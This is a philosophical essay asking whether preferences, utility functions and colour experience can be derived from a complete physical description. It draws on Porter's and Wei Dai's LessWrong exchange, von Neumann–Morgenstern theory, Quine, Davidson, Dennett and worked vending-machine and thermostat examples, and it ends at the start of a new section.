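# Can a utility function be read off a physical description of a mind? The argument and its parallel with colour

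## What would it mean to find a utility function or a colour in a physical description?

A complete physical description of a person would list the particles in her body, their arrangement and the laws by which they move. It would have no entry for what she wants or for the red she sees when she looks at a tomato. Some philosophers think that wants and colours are still present in the description, as a river is present in a list of water molecules, while others think that the list leaves something out. Mitchell Porter, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong with a background in theoretical physics, argued in 2009 and 2010 that such a description contains no preferences, utility functions or colour. He made the argument about preferences and utility functions in a comment on Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, and the one about colour in his own post, *Consciousness*.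 Dai replied that we know in principle how to build a machine from a utility function, and so can in principle work back from the machine to the function, but he later conceded that this reply fails for colour.

A physical description, in the ideal sense meant here, is a complete account, in the vocabulary of physics, of a system's parts, their arrangement and how they change. Another LessWrong post, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes the view behind this idea, in which there is some basic stuff, perhaps quarks or vibrating strings, and everything there is to know about the world comes down to statements about that stuff. On this view, no basic statement follows logically from the others, and together they determine the world. Nobody has such an account of even a mouse, and the arguments concern what one would contain. "Neuron", "retina" and "choice" are not in the vocabulary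 of physics, so a neuroscientist who reports that a cell in the retina responds to long-wave light has already translated part of the physical description into other terms.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises it as a subjective comparative evaluation. An evaluation is not a statement of fact, but whether a person makes a given evaluation is a fact about her, and one might hope to find that fact in a description of her particles.

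An agent ranks outcomes, which makes her utility function harder to find in a physical description than it might seem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. A record of which objects she picks up would not by itself reveal her aim. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition, a preference would be a pattern of behaviour that an observer could look for in the body's movements. According to the encyclopedia, economists have mostly not followed him, and economics and psychology now usually treat a preference as a mental ranking that an agent can have without ever facing the choice.

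A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent's preferences follow the expected value of the numbers. To get the expected value of a gamble, multiply the number of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to construct such numbers from preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem sets four conditions on how an agent ranks gambles:

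- Of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
- If she likes one gamble at least as well as a second, and the second at least as well as a third, she likes the first at least as well as the third (transitivity).
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity).
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A, with D otherwise, to an equal chance of B, with D otherwise (independence).

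For any agent who meets all four, a utility function exists.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. Give A the number 1 and C the number 0. The gamble is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the agent likes B exactly as much, so B must also get 0.7. We could instead give A 15 and C 5. The gamble would then be worth 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, so B would get 12. Multiplying each number in the first set by 10 and adding 5 gives the second set.

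The same reasoning covers every outcome that ranks between A and C. Once someone has picked numbers for A and C, the agent's attitude to gambles determines the rest. This is why the other half of the theorem, the uniqueness result, holds: if u and v are both utility functions for the same preferences, then v = a × u + b, where a is a positive number. Only the scale and the zero point are free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. It therefore makes no sense to call B 70 per cent as good as A, because the other set of numbers would make it 80 per cent. But the gap between A and B is three tenths of the gap between A and C in both sets. Other kinds of change misrepresent the agent's preferences. Squaring the first set, for example, gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in order but wrongly implies that a 49 per cent chance of A would be enough to match B.

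An agent can have preferences but no utility function. The encyclopedia describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. No assignment of utilities can represent these preferences, because the utility of box 1 would have to be greater than itself. Other people cannot rank some options at all, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. So someone searching a physical description might find real preferences but no utility function.

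The theorem also starts from preferences. Someone who already knows how an agent ranks every gamble can compute the numbers, but someone who has only the particles must find the ranking first, and von Neumann and Morgenstern do not explain how to do that. Writing down a function that takes physical worlds as its input is not enough either. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which argues that rational agents need not have such functions, points out that if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to include a beauty detector. There are infinitely many functions of physical worlds, and finding the agent's utility function means finding out which of them, if any, is hers.

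### Four questions about a table

People who ask whether something is "in the physics" may be asking whether a word for it occurs in the description, whether the physical facts determine it, whether someone could derive it from those facts, or whether there is only one right answer. These questions can have different answers, even for an ordinary table.

The absence of the word "table" from a physical description proves very little, because "river" and "retina" are absent too. The physical facts do fix the table, since no possible world matches ours particle for particle and lacks it. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that there can be no difference in the tables without a difference in the physical facts. Being a table may depend partly on what people use the thing for, however, and people's purposes are among the matters in dispute. Porter met the same difficulty when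 a commenter on *Consciousness* brought up her sweater. He set its purpose aside and treated it as an object of a certain size, shape and substance. The table can likewise be treated as a rigid, level surface at about waist height.

If we understand the table in that way, we can also derive its presence from a physical description. Someone who knew where all the particles were, what forces held them together, and what a table is could work out that there was one in the room without any further observation, though it would take her a long time.

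Even when a description fixes a utility, a reasoner may be unable to derive it, as a puzzle from *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* shows. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. An endless string of digits can represent the history of the world, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. The whole string fixes the utility. But a computer that reads the digits one at a time, looking for the 1, will run forever if the agent never pushes the button, because no finite stretch of zeros rules out a later push. An ideal reasoner who could take in the entire string at once could derive the utility. Whether something is derivable "in principle" therefore depends on what we allow the reasoner to do.

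That leaves uniqueness. A few molecules at the table's edge are working loose, and neither physics nor the meaning of "table" settles whether they still belong to it. Several slightly different collections of molecules therefore have an equal claim to be the table, which is harmless. The choice between the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 and the utilities 15, 12 and 5 is also harmless, since both sets express the same preferences. It would matter if the same facts about an agent fitted two utility functions equally well, one ranking A above C and the other ranking C above A. When the same facts fit incompatible answers equally well, the answer is underdetermined. This can happen even where the physical facts fix everything there is to fix, because there may be no further fact that favours one answer.

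### Jackson's location problem

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), the philosopher Frank Jackson calls the general problem the location problem. As Yablo explains in *Red, Bitter, Best*, a critical notice of the book, anyone who claims to give a complete account of reality with a few basic notions must say what becomes of everything the account leaves unnamed. Under Jackson's test, a feature is real only if the basic account entails it, meaning that the account could not be true without the feature's being there. Physicalists, who hold that the basic account is a physical one, must therefore show that the physical truths entail the truths about minds, colours and right conduct, or else deny that there are any.

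To find something in a physical description, one first has to know what to look for. For free will, Jackson would start by collecting people's judgements about which actions, real and imagined, count as free. From these he would work out the role that freedom plays in ordinary thinking, then ask whether anything in the physical account plays that role. He treats ethics the same way. On his view, rightness is whatever property plays the rightness role in folk morality, as it would be after debate and critical reflection. Jackson argues that this must be a descriptive property, meaning one that can be stated without evaluative words. Two actions alike in every descriptive respect cannot differ in rightness, so one could in theory list the full descriptive nature of every possible right action, and an action would be right exactly when its description was on the list.

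Yablo accepts much of this but thinks the result is weaker than it looks. His example is the word "reasonable", which Jackson's account of mature morality seems to need. Supervenience shows at most that any good candidate for what "reasonable" stands for will be a descriptive property. There may be many good candidates, with nothing to make one of them *the* property of reasonableness, and people could keep disputing particular cases. Much the same objection applies to preferences. Proving that an agent's wants depend wholly on physical facts about it would leave open whether those facts single out one ranking.

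Jackson also argues that physicalists must hold that the mental truths can be deduced a priori from the physical ones, which many of them do not want to accept. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, yet many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that water could not have been anything else. A physicalist might hope to say something similar about the mind, that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones although nobody could deduce the one from the other. Jackson thinks this position is unstable. Take "H2O fills the lake" and "water fills the lake". A person may understand both sentences and be unable to deduce the second from the first, but only because she does not know that the clear, drinkable liquid around her is H2O. Once she learns this, she can make the deduction. If physicalism is true, any missing context of this kind is also a physical fact, so someone who had all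 the physical facts could deduce the mental truths without further observation. As Yablo notes, few philosophers object to the entailment test. They disagree about the step from what the physical facts necessitate to what a person could deduce from them.

### Two senses of colour, two concepts of a mental state

Jackson applies his test to colour too. He says ordinary thought treats yellowness as the property an object presents to people when it looks yellow. An object can present a property to someone only if the property has effects on her, and only complexes of physical properties cause things to look yellow. He concludes that yellowness is such a complex. If the argument works, it locates surface colour, meaning the colour ascribed to an object, such as the red of a tomato. But its first premise uses the phrase "looks yellow", which involves colour experience, meaning what it is like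 for someone to see a colour.

Surface colour and the experience of colour can each occur without the other. A tomato in a closed cupboard keeps its surface colour while nobody sees it. In an example from *Consciousness*, someone who hallucinates a banana experiences yellow with no yellow object in front of her. Porter's argument is about the experience, and he grants that the redness he means is not a property of the apple on the tree.

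Words for mental states are ambiguous in a similar way. They can refer to functional states, which are defined by their causes, their effects and their relations to other states. In this sense, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads a person to wince and call a doctor. The same words can also express phenomenal concepts, which pick out states by how they feel. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, builds his case on this distinction, though he calls the functional kind "psychological". He expects science to explain how a brain discriminates between stimuli, integrates information and produces reports. He thinks almost everything in the world can be explained in more basic terms, but that consciousness is probably an exception. When he is absorbed in an orange sensation, he writes, the experience still needs explaining after someone has explained the discrimination and the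 action.

Chalmers admits that he cannot prove this. In his informal surveys, people side with him by two or three to one. The rest understand the question but think that once the functions are explained, nothing is left to explain. Many of them are functionalists, who hold that mental states are functional states, whatever they are made of. On their view, the phenomenal concept and the functional concept refer to the same state.

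Preference fits a functional concept more easily. To say that someone prefers tea to coffee is largely to say what she would choose, given her beliefs, and what would please or disappoint her. Wanting also has a felt side, most obviously in a craving, but the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't refer to it, and an agent that felt nothing could satisfy all four.

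## Why say that preferences are missing from a physical description?

Porter's comment was a reply to a puzzle that Wei Dai posed in December 2009 in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*. Dai imagined an agent with two parts. The "master", standing for the unconscious parts of a human mind, wants health, sex, status and power, but cannot act. The "slave", standing for the conscious parts, does all the acting and talking, and wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want. The master steers the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its goals, normally without the slave knowing. For example, the master may give the slave a love of mathematics as a route to status. The slave may then spend years on number theory, sincerely claiming to love mathematics for its own sake, until one day it decides that mathematics is a waste of time and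 goes into politics.

Some people on the forum hoped to write a procedure that would extract a person's preferences and make them consistent. Dai asked what such a procedure should return for this agent. If we look at the agent as a whole, the master's goals seem to be the real ones, because nobody counts a subroutine's goal among a mind's true preferences. But the slave is the conscious part, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave could also overthrow the master, for instance by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the master had time to delete the slave's altruism. But if we chose the slave's preferences, the answer would depend on the day we extracted them. Dai also considered a compromise between the two, which he associated with the economist Robin Hanson, but admitted that he didn't understand the reasons for it.

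Dai had stipulated what each part wants, so his puzzle would remain even for someone who knew all the goals involved. Porter started further back. Nobody stipulates the goals of a real person, and he argued that a physical description would not supply them. His comment makes four claims:

1. A physical description of the world contains no preferences, wants or utility functions.
2. Anyone who ascribes a preference to a physical system is interpreting it, as we do when we ascribe a meaning to one of its states.
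3. Decision theory cannot fill the gap, because it takes goals or utilities for granted from the start.
4. Extracting or extrapolating preferences depends on a value system.

### Gliders that the rule does not mention

The claim that physics contains no wants is literally true, but it proves little. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses John Conway's Game of Life, a toy world in which one can check every detail. The world is a grid of square cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. Time moves in ticks, and three rules make up the whole physics. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. In all other cases, it is off.

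Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, change shape at each tick and regain their original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. The rule doesn't mention gliders or even movement, only when cells switch on and off. Yet anyone who sets out the five cells and applies the rule will get a glider. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and other parts. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell. The computer could run a chess program, and an observer who knew this could predict its next state by looking for a good chess move, without calculating trillions of cells.

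As with the table, the rule and the starting position determine the gliders without naming them. The physical facts might determine preferences in the same way, and Porter's first claim doesn't rule this out. To reach his conclusion, he needs the stronger claim that those facts do not fully determine an agent's preferences. His talk of interpretation suggests that he believed something like this, but the only support he gives for it in the comment is the comparison with meaning.

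### Decision theory and the extractor's values

Porter was right that decision theory starts from goals or preferences, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does. He imagined a future theory of how an agent should choose among changes to its own decision-making, and wrote that even this would not help anyone find decisions in a world described without them. But his point gives little support to his conclusion. A grocer cannot work out from arithmetic alone how many apples are in the shop, but there is still a definite number. If decision theory doesn't identify which physical systems have which goals, another discipline, such as psychology, may help.

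The claim about value systems treats two tasks as one: reporting what an agent wants, and deciding what a wiser or more unified version of the agent would want, or whose wants to serve. Dai's puzzle is mostly about the second task, and there Porter's claim is plausible. One commenter on the post happily agreed that there was no objectively right method. He would extract the slave's preferences if he were the slave, and might side with whichever part he found more appealing if he met such creatures as aliens. But reporting that the master wants status and the slave wants to prove theorems requires no such choice, just as a historian can say what a tyrant wanted without approving of it.

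Describing what an agent wants is harder to separate from extrapolating it when the agent makes mistakes. Another commenter brought up people whose goals rest on delusions. Without the false beliefs, very little may be left, with no principled way to say what such a person "really" wants. A defender of extraction replied that the line between beliefs and wants need not already exist in the person, and that a good procedure for improving him might draw it. But the procedure's designer then has to decide what counts as an improvement. A normative assumption is a premise about what should count as a preference or an error that observation alone does not supply. If every report of what someone wants needs such an assumption, Porter's claim about values applies to plain description as well as to extrapolation.

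### Is a thermostat's goal a matter of interpretation?

Some of Porter's readers thought the simplest cases needed no interpretation. One of them pointed to the thermostat, whose workings closely match a function that measures how far the room is from a certain temperature. He proposed a general test: a system prefers a state if a function that optimises for that state closely approximates the system's physics. Someone objected that what a system tends to do is a poor guide to what it wants, since people often fail to bring about what they want. He then revised the test so that we draw a boundary around the agent and compare what its surroundings do when it is there with what they would do without it.

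A defender of Porter answered that physics does not determine where the boundary goes or which theory we use to work out what would have happened otherwise, so both require interpretation. The best reply in the thread was that these choices might make very little difference. Predicting any physical system depends on assumptions about induction, yet we don't conclude that anything might happen next. This could be right about preferences, but someone would have to show that different sensible boundaries lead to the same answer. They don't for Dai's agent, since a boundary around the whole agent gives a desire for status and power, while a boundary around the slave gives, for the time being, a desire to do mathematics. Another commenter would have drawn neither boundary, because he thought that the two parts were not agents and that asking whose preferences are real projected agency onto them.

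### Quine and Davidson on interpretation

Porter's comparison of wants with meanings has a long history. The American philosopher Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that the facts do not settle what people's words mean. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) explains that he opposed a picture of language as a museum, in which meanings are the exhibits, words are the labels, and changing languages just means changing the labels. Quine held that two translation manuals could both fit everything that speakers of a language say, yet give translations that differ significantly in meaning. In his best-known example, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might stand for rabbits, for brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or for attached rabbit parts.

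In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained that readers had made too much of his rabbit example, and he set out what he considered the real argument. Suppose that two physical theories, A and B, contradict each other but fit every possible observation. A translator meets a physicist who speaks an unknown language. She can match his reports of observable events with her own by noticing what prompts them. For his theoretical sentences, her only real check on a translation is whether it implies the right observations. A and B imply the same observations, so she may be able to credit him with either theory, perhaps with equally convenient translations, and no new experiment can settle which one he holds. If she questions him, she will have to translate his answers too.

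Quine insisted that this problem comes on top of any uncertainty about physics. A translator who has adopted A herself may still be free to say that the foreigner believes B. He also denied that the answer was hidden in the foreigner's brain, and doubted that it means anything to ask which theory the foreigner "really" believes. Porter needs a claim this strong because a complete physical description would remove all uncertainty about physics and include every fact about the brain. If preferences are still underdetermined, the reason cannot be a lack of data.

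However, the argument has less force for ordinary wants, such as a wish for a cup of tea, which are far removed from theoretical physics. Quine addressed it to people who already accept that incompatible theories can fit all possible observations. He said that how much indeterminacy they must admit depends on how much of physics they think such observations leave undecided. He thought this included ordinary statements about bodies, but someone who thinks it includes only the most abstract theories need admit indeterminacy only there. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* also treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree, and guesses that the degree is not very high.

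Quine's view may also seem to make nonsense of our own words. If a translator could correctly take Smith's "rabbit" to refer to cabbages, and Smith and Quine did not differ physically in any relevant way, how could Quine be sure that his own "rabbit" refers to rabbits? *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) replies that, for Quine, to say what Smith's word refers to is only to say that a certain pairing of Smith's words with ours belongs to a successful translation. If we treated preferences similarly, "She wants tea" would mean that this want belongs to a successful interpretation of her, and there would be no further fact about her wants that such an interpretation could miss.

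Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, extended the problem from words to whole minds. On his view, an interpreter must work out what a person believes, wants and means all together, because the evidence never bears on just one of them. Suppose a woman takes the left-hand of two cups. She may want tea and believe that the cup holds tea, or want coffee and believe that it holds coffee. Asking her will help only if the interpreter knows what she means by "tea". Her later behaviour, such as tasting the drink, complaining about it or ordering another, will rule out many combinations of belief, desire and meaning. It remains an open question whether all possible evidence would leave only one.

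Davidson was not worried if several interpretations remained. In a passage that Dennett quotes, he compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is at 0 degrees Celsius, but the two readings do not conflict, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. If Davidson was right, choosing between two interpretations of a person is as harmless as choosing the scale and zero point of a utility function.

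### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett agrees with Davidson that interpretations are constrained by something real, but thinks rival interpretations can conflict. His account starts from the way people predict one another, which he calls the intentional stance (Dennett 1981, *True Believers*). First we decide to treat something as a rational agent. Then we work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Finally we predict that it will do what would best serve those wants if the beliefs were true. For people, the list of wants begins with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, and we add others as means to these or because people tell us about them. The word "ought" puts a normative assumption into the method from the beginning.

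One objection is that this method would have us attribute wants to everything. A lectern behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that this description gives us no new predictions, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up a desire to match. But with people, the stance often predicts behaviour when no other practical method would.

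A being with unlimited powers of calculation would have no practical need of the intentional stance, but Dennett argues that it would miss something objective if it ignored what people want. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from particle physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they foresee each motion of his fingers and vocal cords. They could still fail to see that countless other motions, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, which Dennett counts as an objective fact. In a second example, a Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone to bring home a bottle of wine. Both predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The human predicts this from the conversation alone, while the Martian has to compute every turn and near-collision on the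 way.

*Real Patterns* gives a test for when such a pattern is real. Dennett prints a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in which black bars alternate with white ones and a few dots are wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 binary digits (bits). Another method is to send the instruction "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then list the exceptions. Writing a number up to 900 takes ten bits, so ten exceptions add only 100 bits to a short instruction. With ninety exceptions this method saves nothing, though cleverer codes might. For Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds that description. By this standard, a person's wants are real if describing her in terms of wants and beliefs captures her behaviour far more briefly than a list of her movements would. So even if Porter is right that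 ascribing a preference is an act of interpretation, it doesn't follow that the preference is imaginary.

But the test allows more than one pattern in the same data. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have each worked out an interpretation of a woman named Ella. Both predict her well, and each attributes his own failures to noise. They usually agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings never conflict like this. If Ella does kill herself, Brown was right about that, but Jones may have been right about other things of equal weight, and neither may be able to improve his interpretation by studying his failures. A complete physical description would settle in advance whether she will kill herself, but on Dennett's view it need not settle which set of beliefs and desires is hers. He thinks the choice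 between two such patterns is up to the observer, who may care more about simplicity or more about accuracy.

This comes close to the underdetermination Porter needs, though it is only a possibility. Dennett constructed Ella's case to show that a stable tie between interpretations is coherent, and he gives no example of a real person with two equally good ones. Ten years earlier, in *True Believers*, he had called radically different interpretations important in theory but practically negligible for human beings. Millhouse (2021) wants a firmer realism and proposes testing how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short computer program should be enough to carry out the interpretation. That would exclude interpretations that need elaborate ad hoc rules, but two short programs could still produce different interpretations.

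Dennett's test is also difficult to apply to Dai's question because the two have different purposes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later LessWrong post, says that Dennett ascribes wants in order to predict behaviour, while people who want to extract preferences hope to satisfy them. The wants that best predict behaviour need not be the ones we ought to satisfy. The post also holds that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world". Human beings find it natural to ascribe similar preferences to one another because they evolved to understand other people by using their own minds as a model. An observer without this evolved ability could predict us just as well and describe our wants quite differently.

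### Wants as functional states

A realist can answer that a preference is something inside the person, and that interpreters only guess at it. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes a realist who thinks that having a belief is like having a virus. On this view, either your brain is in a state that amounts to believing there is milk in the fridge or it isn't, and a good enough brain science could find out which, even if you refused to say. Jerry Fodor held a strong version of this view, in which beliefs and desires are formulas written in the brain in a "language of thought".

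Functionalists can be realists about wants without expecting to find sentences in the brain. For them, a person's preference for tea is whatever state has the right role in her choices, given her beliefs. The physical facts fix the causes and effects of her internal states, and therefore whether any state plays this role. If one does, she prefers tea, even if the physical description doesn't include the word "preference". Dennett's example of a spark plug illustrates this, although he uses it for a different purpose. Many different devices will work in the same socket of an engine, and a description of the engine's atoms would not include the term "spark plug", but it would still fix whether the engine had one.

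In the discussion under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter called Veedrac defended realism with the example of temperature. It is arbitrary whether we give hotter things higher or lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argued, there may be many ways to write someone's preferences as a function, but it is still a fact that she prefers a happy life to one of pure agony. The comparison works for temperature because we can tell which of two bodies is hotter without choosing a scale, since heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one. Functionalists hope that causal roles will likewise determine what someone prefers without our having to choose a function first.

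Whether preferences can be read off a physical description depends on how much the roles of beliefs and desires rule out. The role of a desire mentions beliefs, and the role of a belief mentions desires, so the example of the two cups of tea and coffee is still a problem. If two ways of sorting a person's internal states into beliefs and desires both satisfied the definitions, insisting that the states were real would not help. Dennett's discussion of the thermostat gives some reason to expect that this would seldom happen in people. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in its workings makes its states about heat. Fewer interpretations fit as it gains eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Dennett thinks that in practice only one interpretation will eventually be left, although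 others will always be possible in principle.

The realist could also consistently say that the physical facts fix a person's preferences even though nobody will ever be able to explain how. If this is true, Porter was wrong to treat preferences as a matter of interpretation, but he was right that we cannot read them off the description. To answer him fully, an opponent must produce a rule that takes a complete physical description and returns the agent's ranking of outcomes. The rule has to settle where the agent begins and ends, which of its states are beliefs and which are wants, and which of its actions are mistakes. Its defender also needs a reason for settling these matters one way rather than another, beyond the fact that the rule gives the preferences we expected.

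## Can a utility function be built into a machine, and the step then reversed?

Wei Dai answered Porter with a sketch of such a rule. In the thread under *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, he agreed that finding an agent's existing preferences was part of the problem, but he thought Porter was overstating its difficulty. Dai thought we know, in principle, how to write down a utility function, write an AI program that acts on it, choose the hardware, and specify the program and hardware together down to the quantum level. The result is a physical description of an object whose utility function we know, because we put it there. To reverse the step, he proposed taking an object whose utility function is unknown, considering every possible implementation of every possible utility function, and checking whether any of them matches the object.

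The forward step here goes from the utility function to the physical specification, and the backward step reverses this. Nobody could carry out Dai's search, because it would have to cover every physical variant of every machine that could run a suitable program, and even a scratch on the casing makes a new variant. But a method that works in principle would be enough to answer Porter.

Being able to carry out a step does not guarantee that we can reverse it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 7 can't tell whether they were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. Let u be the utility function, d everything else the builder chooses, such as the program's design and the materials, and F(u, d) the resulting physical specification. Given a specification p, Dai's search collects every u for which some d makes F(u, d) equal to p. Two conditions must hold for this search to identify a mind's utility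 function. It must find at least one u, so every mind we care about must be the output of some forward step. If it finds several, they must differ only in scale and zero point, so utility functions that express different preferences must never produce the same specification. Dai's forward step guarantees neither condition, because it shows only that every utility function can be built into at least one machine.

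### Three drinks machines

Imagine three vending machines that serve tea, coffee and water and sometimes run out of one or two of them. The first has a memory cell for each drink, holding 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. When a customer presses the button, a circuit compares the numbers for the drinks in stock and the machine serves the drink with the largest. The second machine works the same way but stores 30, 2 and 1. The third stores a table instead of numbers for the drinks. The table has one line for each of the seven combinations of drinks that might be in stock, and each line gives the drink to serve: tea if there is any, otherwise coffee if there is any, and water if there is nothing else.

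A customer could not tell these machines apart. Yet 3, 2, 1 and 30, 2, 1 are different utility functions, not one function in different units, because they rank some gambles differently. With the first set of numbers, a gamble that gives a 10 per cent chance of tea and otherwise water is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. This is less than the 2 for coffee, so an agent with this utility function would take the coffee. With the second set, the same gamble is worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, so the agent would take the gamble.

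Unlike the customer, Dai's search uses what is inside the machines, so it would find the first among those built from 3, 2, 1 and the second among those built from 30, 2, 1. But the machines never face a gamble, so only the order of the numbers affects what they do. An engineer who starts from 30, 2, 1 could therefore store 3, 2, 1 instead to save space, since 30 takes five binary digits and 3 takes two. Her machine could be identical, particle for particle, to one whose builder meant 3, 2, 1, so two different utility functions could produce the same machine.

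This problem goes away if the machine also has a unit that multiplies each number by a probability and adds up the results, and customers can choose gambles from the menu. The thrifty engineer can no longer store 3 in place of 30, because her machine would reject gambles it should accept. The size of the stored numbers now affects behaviour as well as their order, so the search can recover them up to scale and zero point. Whether a number in a memory cell is a utility therefore depends on what the rest of the machine does with it, and the intention of the person who stored it is not enough.

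The table machine has the opposite problem. If we search only for machines that store a number for each drink and serve the one with the largest, we find no match, although this machine's choices are perfectly orderly. If we relax the template to include any machine that always serves the highest-ranked drink, the table machine matches 3, 2, 1, but also 30, 2, 1 and every other set of numbers in that order. Such tables soon become enormous, however. With twenty drinks, the first machine would need twenty numbers, while the table machine would need 1,048,575 lines. A brain has too little room to list a response to every situation it might meet, so real minds are unlikely to be pure tables, though they may not resemble the first machine either.

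### Nesov's objection and the theory of flaws

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, thought the physics was a distraction and that it was enough to consider computer programs. His main objection was that Dai's search would usually find nothing, because taking an AI design with a slot for preferences and filling the slot in every possible way produces only a small fraction of all possible programs. He also thought a match would be of little use. The people in this discussion wanted to turn a muddled human's preferences into the goals of an efficient AI, and if the human were already equivalent to such an AI, there would be nothing left to do. He thought they had to start with arbitrary programs and understand what a program is deeply enough to see preferences in it.

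Dai replied that he had meant "all possible implementations" to include flawed ones. A person who forgets appointments, misjudges risks and overeats might then still match a utility function, as a poor implementation of it. This answers Nesov's objection, because almost anything will match some utility function if enough flaws are allowed. But Dai recognised that two different utility functions might then map onto the same physical object. He acknowledged that his method therefore also needed a theory of implementation flaws, for judging which of two implementations of a utility function was more flawed.

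Suppose a fourth drinks machine has 3 in the tea cell, 2 in the coffee cell and 1 in the water cell, but its circuit picks the *smallest* number, so it serves water whenever it can. The machine may be meant to favour tea, and somebody has crossed two wires, or the numbers may be costs, in which case it favours water and works perfectly. Whether the wires are crossed depends on the plan for the machine, which a complete physical description would not include, even though it would give the position of every wire.

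As Dai worded it, the theory of flaws would not settle this case. It would rank implementations of a given utility function from better to worse, so it might sort the faulty tea machines by how faulty they are. But deciding whether this object is a worse implementation of a liking for tea than of a liking for water requires comparing flaws across different utility functions. Counting mistakes would not work either. There is always a utility function under which everything the object does is right, so choosing the function under which it makes the fewest mistakes would imply that nobody ever does anything wrong.

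The next commenter in the thread called Dai's proposal far too hand-wavy, but believed that we can in principle get from a system to its preferences by some other route. Another summed up the difficulty as "One agent's bias is another agent's heuristic," and added that the two agents might be physically the same and differ only in how we interpret them. For example, a shopper who looks only at the top shelf may be doing a bad job of finding the cheapest coffee, or a good job of finding a fairly cheap one quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a formal result for agents known only from their behaviour.

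### What a thermostat gives back

The reader who offered the thermostat as a case that needs no interpretation was in effect describing a forward step that a heating engineer can reverse. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Anyone who understood its workings could work out the setting without asking the manufacturer.

But a target doesn't fully specify a utility function. Suppose we score each temperature by its distance from 20 degrees, with lower scores better. An even chance of being exactly right or 4 degrees out then averages 2, which beats being 2.5 degrees out for certain. If we square the distances, the gamble averages 8 and the certain option scores 6.25, so the certain option wins. Both functions describe the thermostat equally well, because no part of it can choose between gambles. We also rely on the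 manufacturer's markings to say whether the thermostat is faulty. If the dial reads 20 and the room settles at 23, we say that the thermostat is out by three degrees. Without the markings, it would be a thermostat in good order that aims at 23.

The thermostat's advocate had drawn a boundary around the agent, but his critic suspected that preference depends on how a system works internally, so that two agents with different preferences might behave identically in every context. The first two drinks machines do so as long as nobody offers them a gamble. The advocate agreed, and proposed looking inside the agent for a "predictive module", the part that holds its map of the world and assigns probabilities to what might happen. He would then replace this map with the truth and see what the agent tries to bring about. He also wanted to distinguish what an agent will attempt with few means, such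 as a person alone in a forest without tools, from what it would attempt with machinery and unlimited computing power.

This proposal would help with the woman who takes the left-hand of two cups. If we gave her a true belief that the cup holds coffee and she then reached for the other one, we would have good reason to think she wanted tea. But we would first have to find the part of her that holds her beliefs. One commenter pointed out that, on some accounts of probability, an agent's initial probabilities for different possible universes express how much it cares about each one, so replacing them with the truth would erase part of what it wants. He thought we could still correct an agent's past errors of calculation, but might have to keep the initial probabilities. Drawing a line between beliefs and wants inside the agent therefore raises the same kind of dispute as drawing a line around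 the agent. An engineer who built the agent out of labelled modules could settle the dispute by reading the labels, but a brain has no labels to read.

### Does physics settle which program an object runs?
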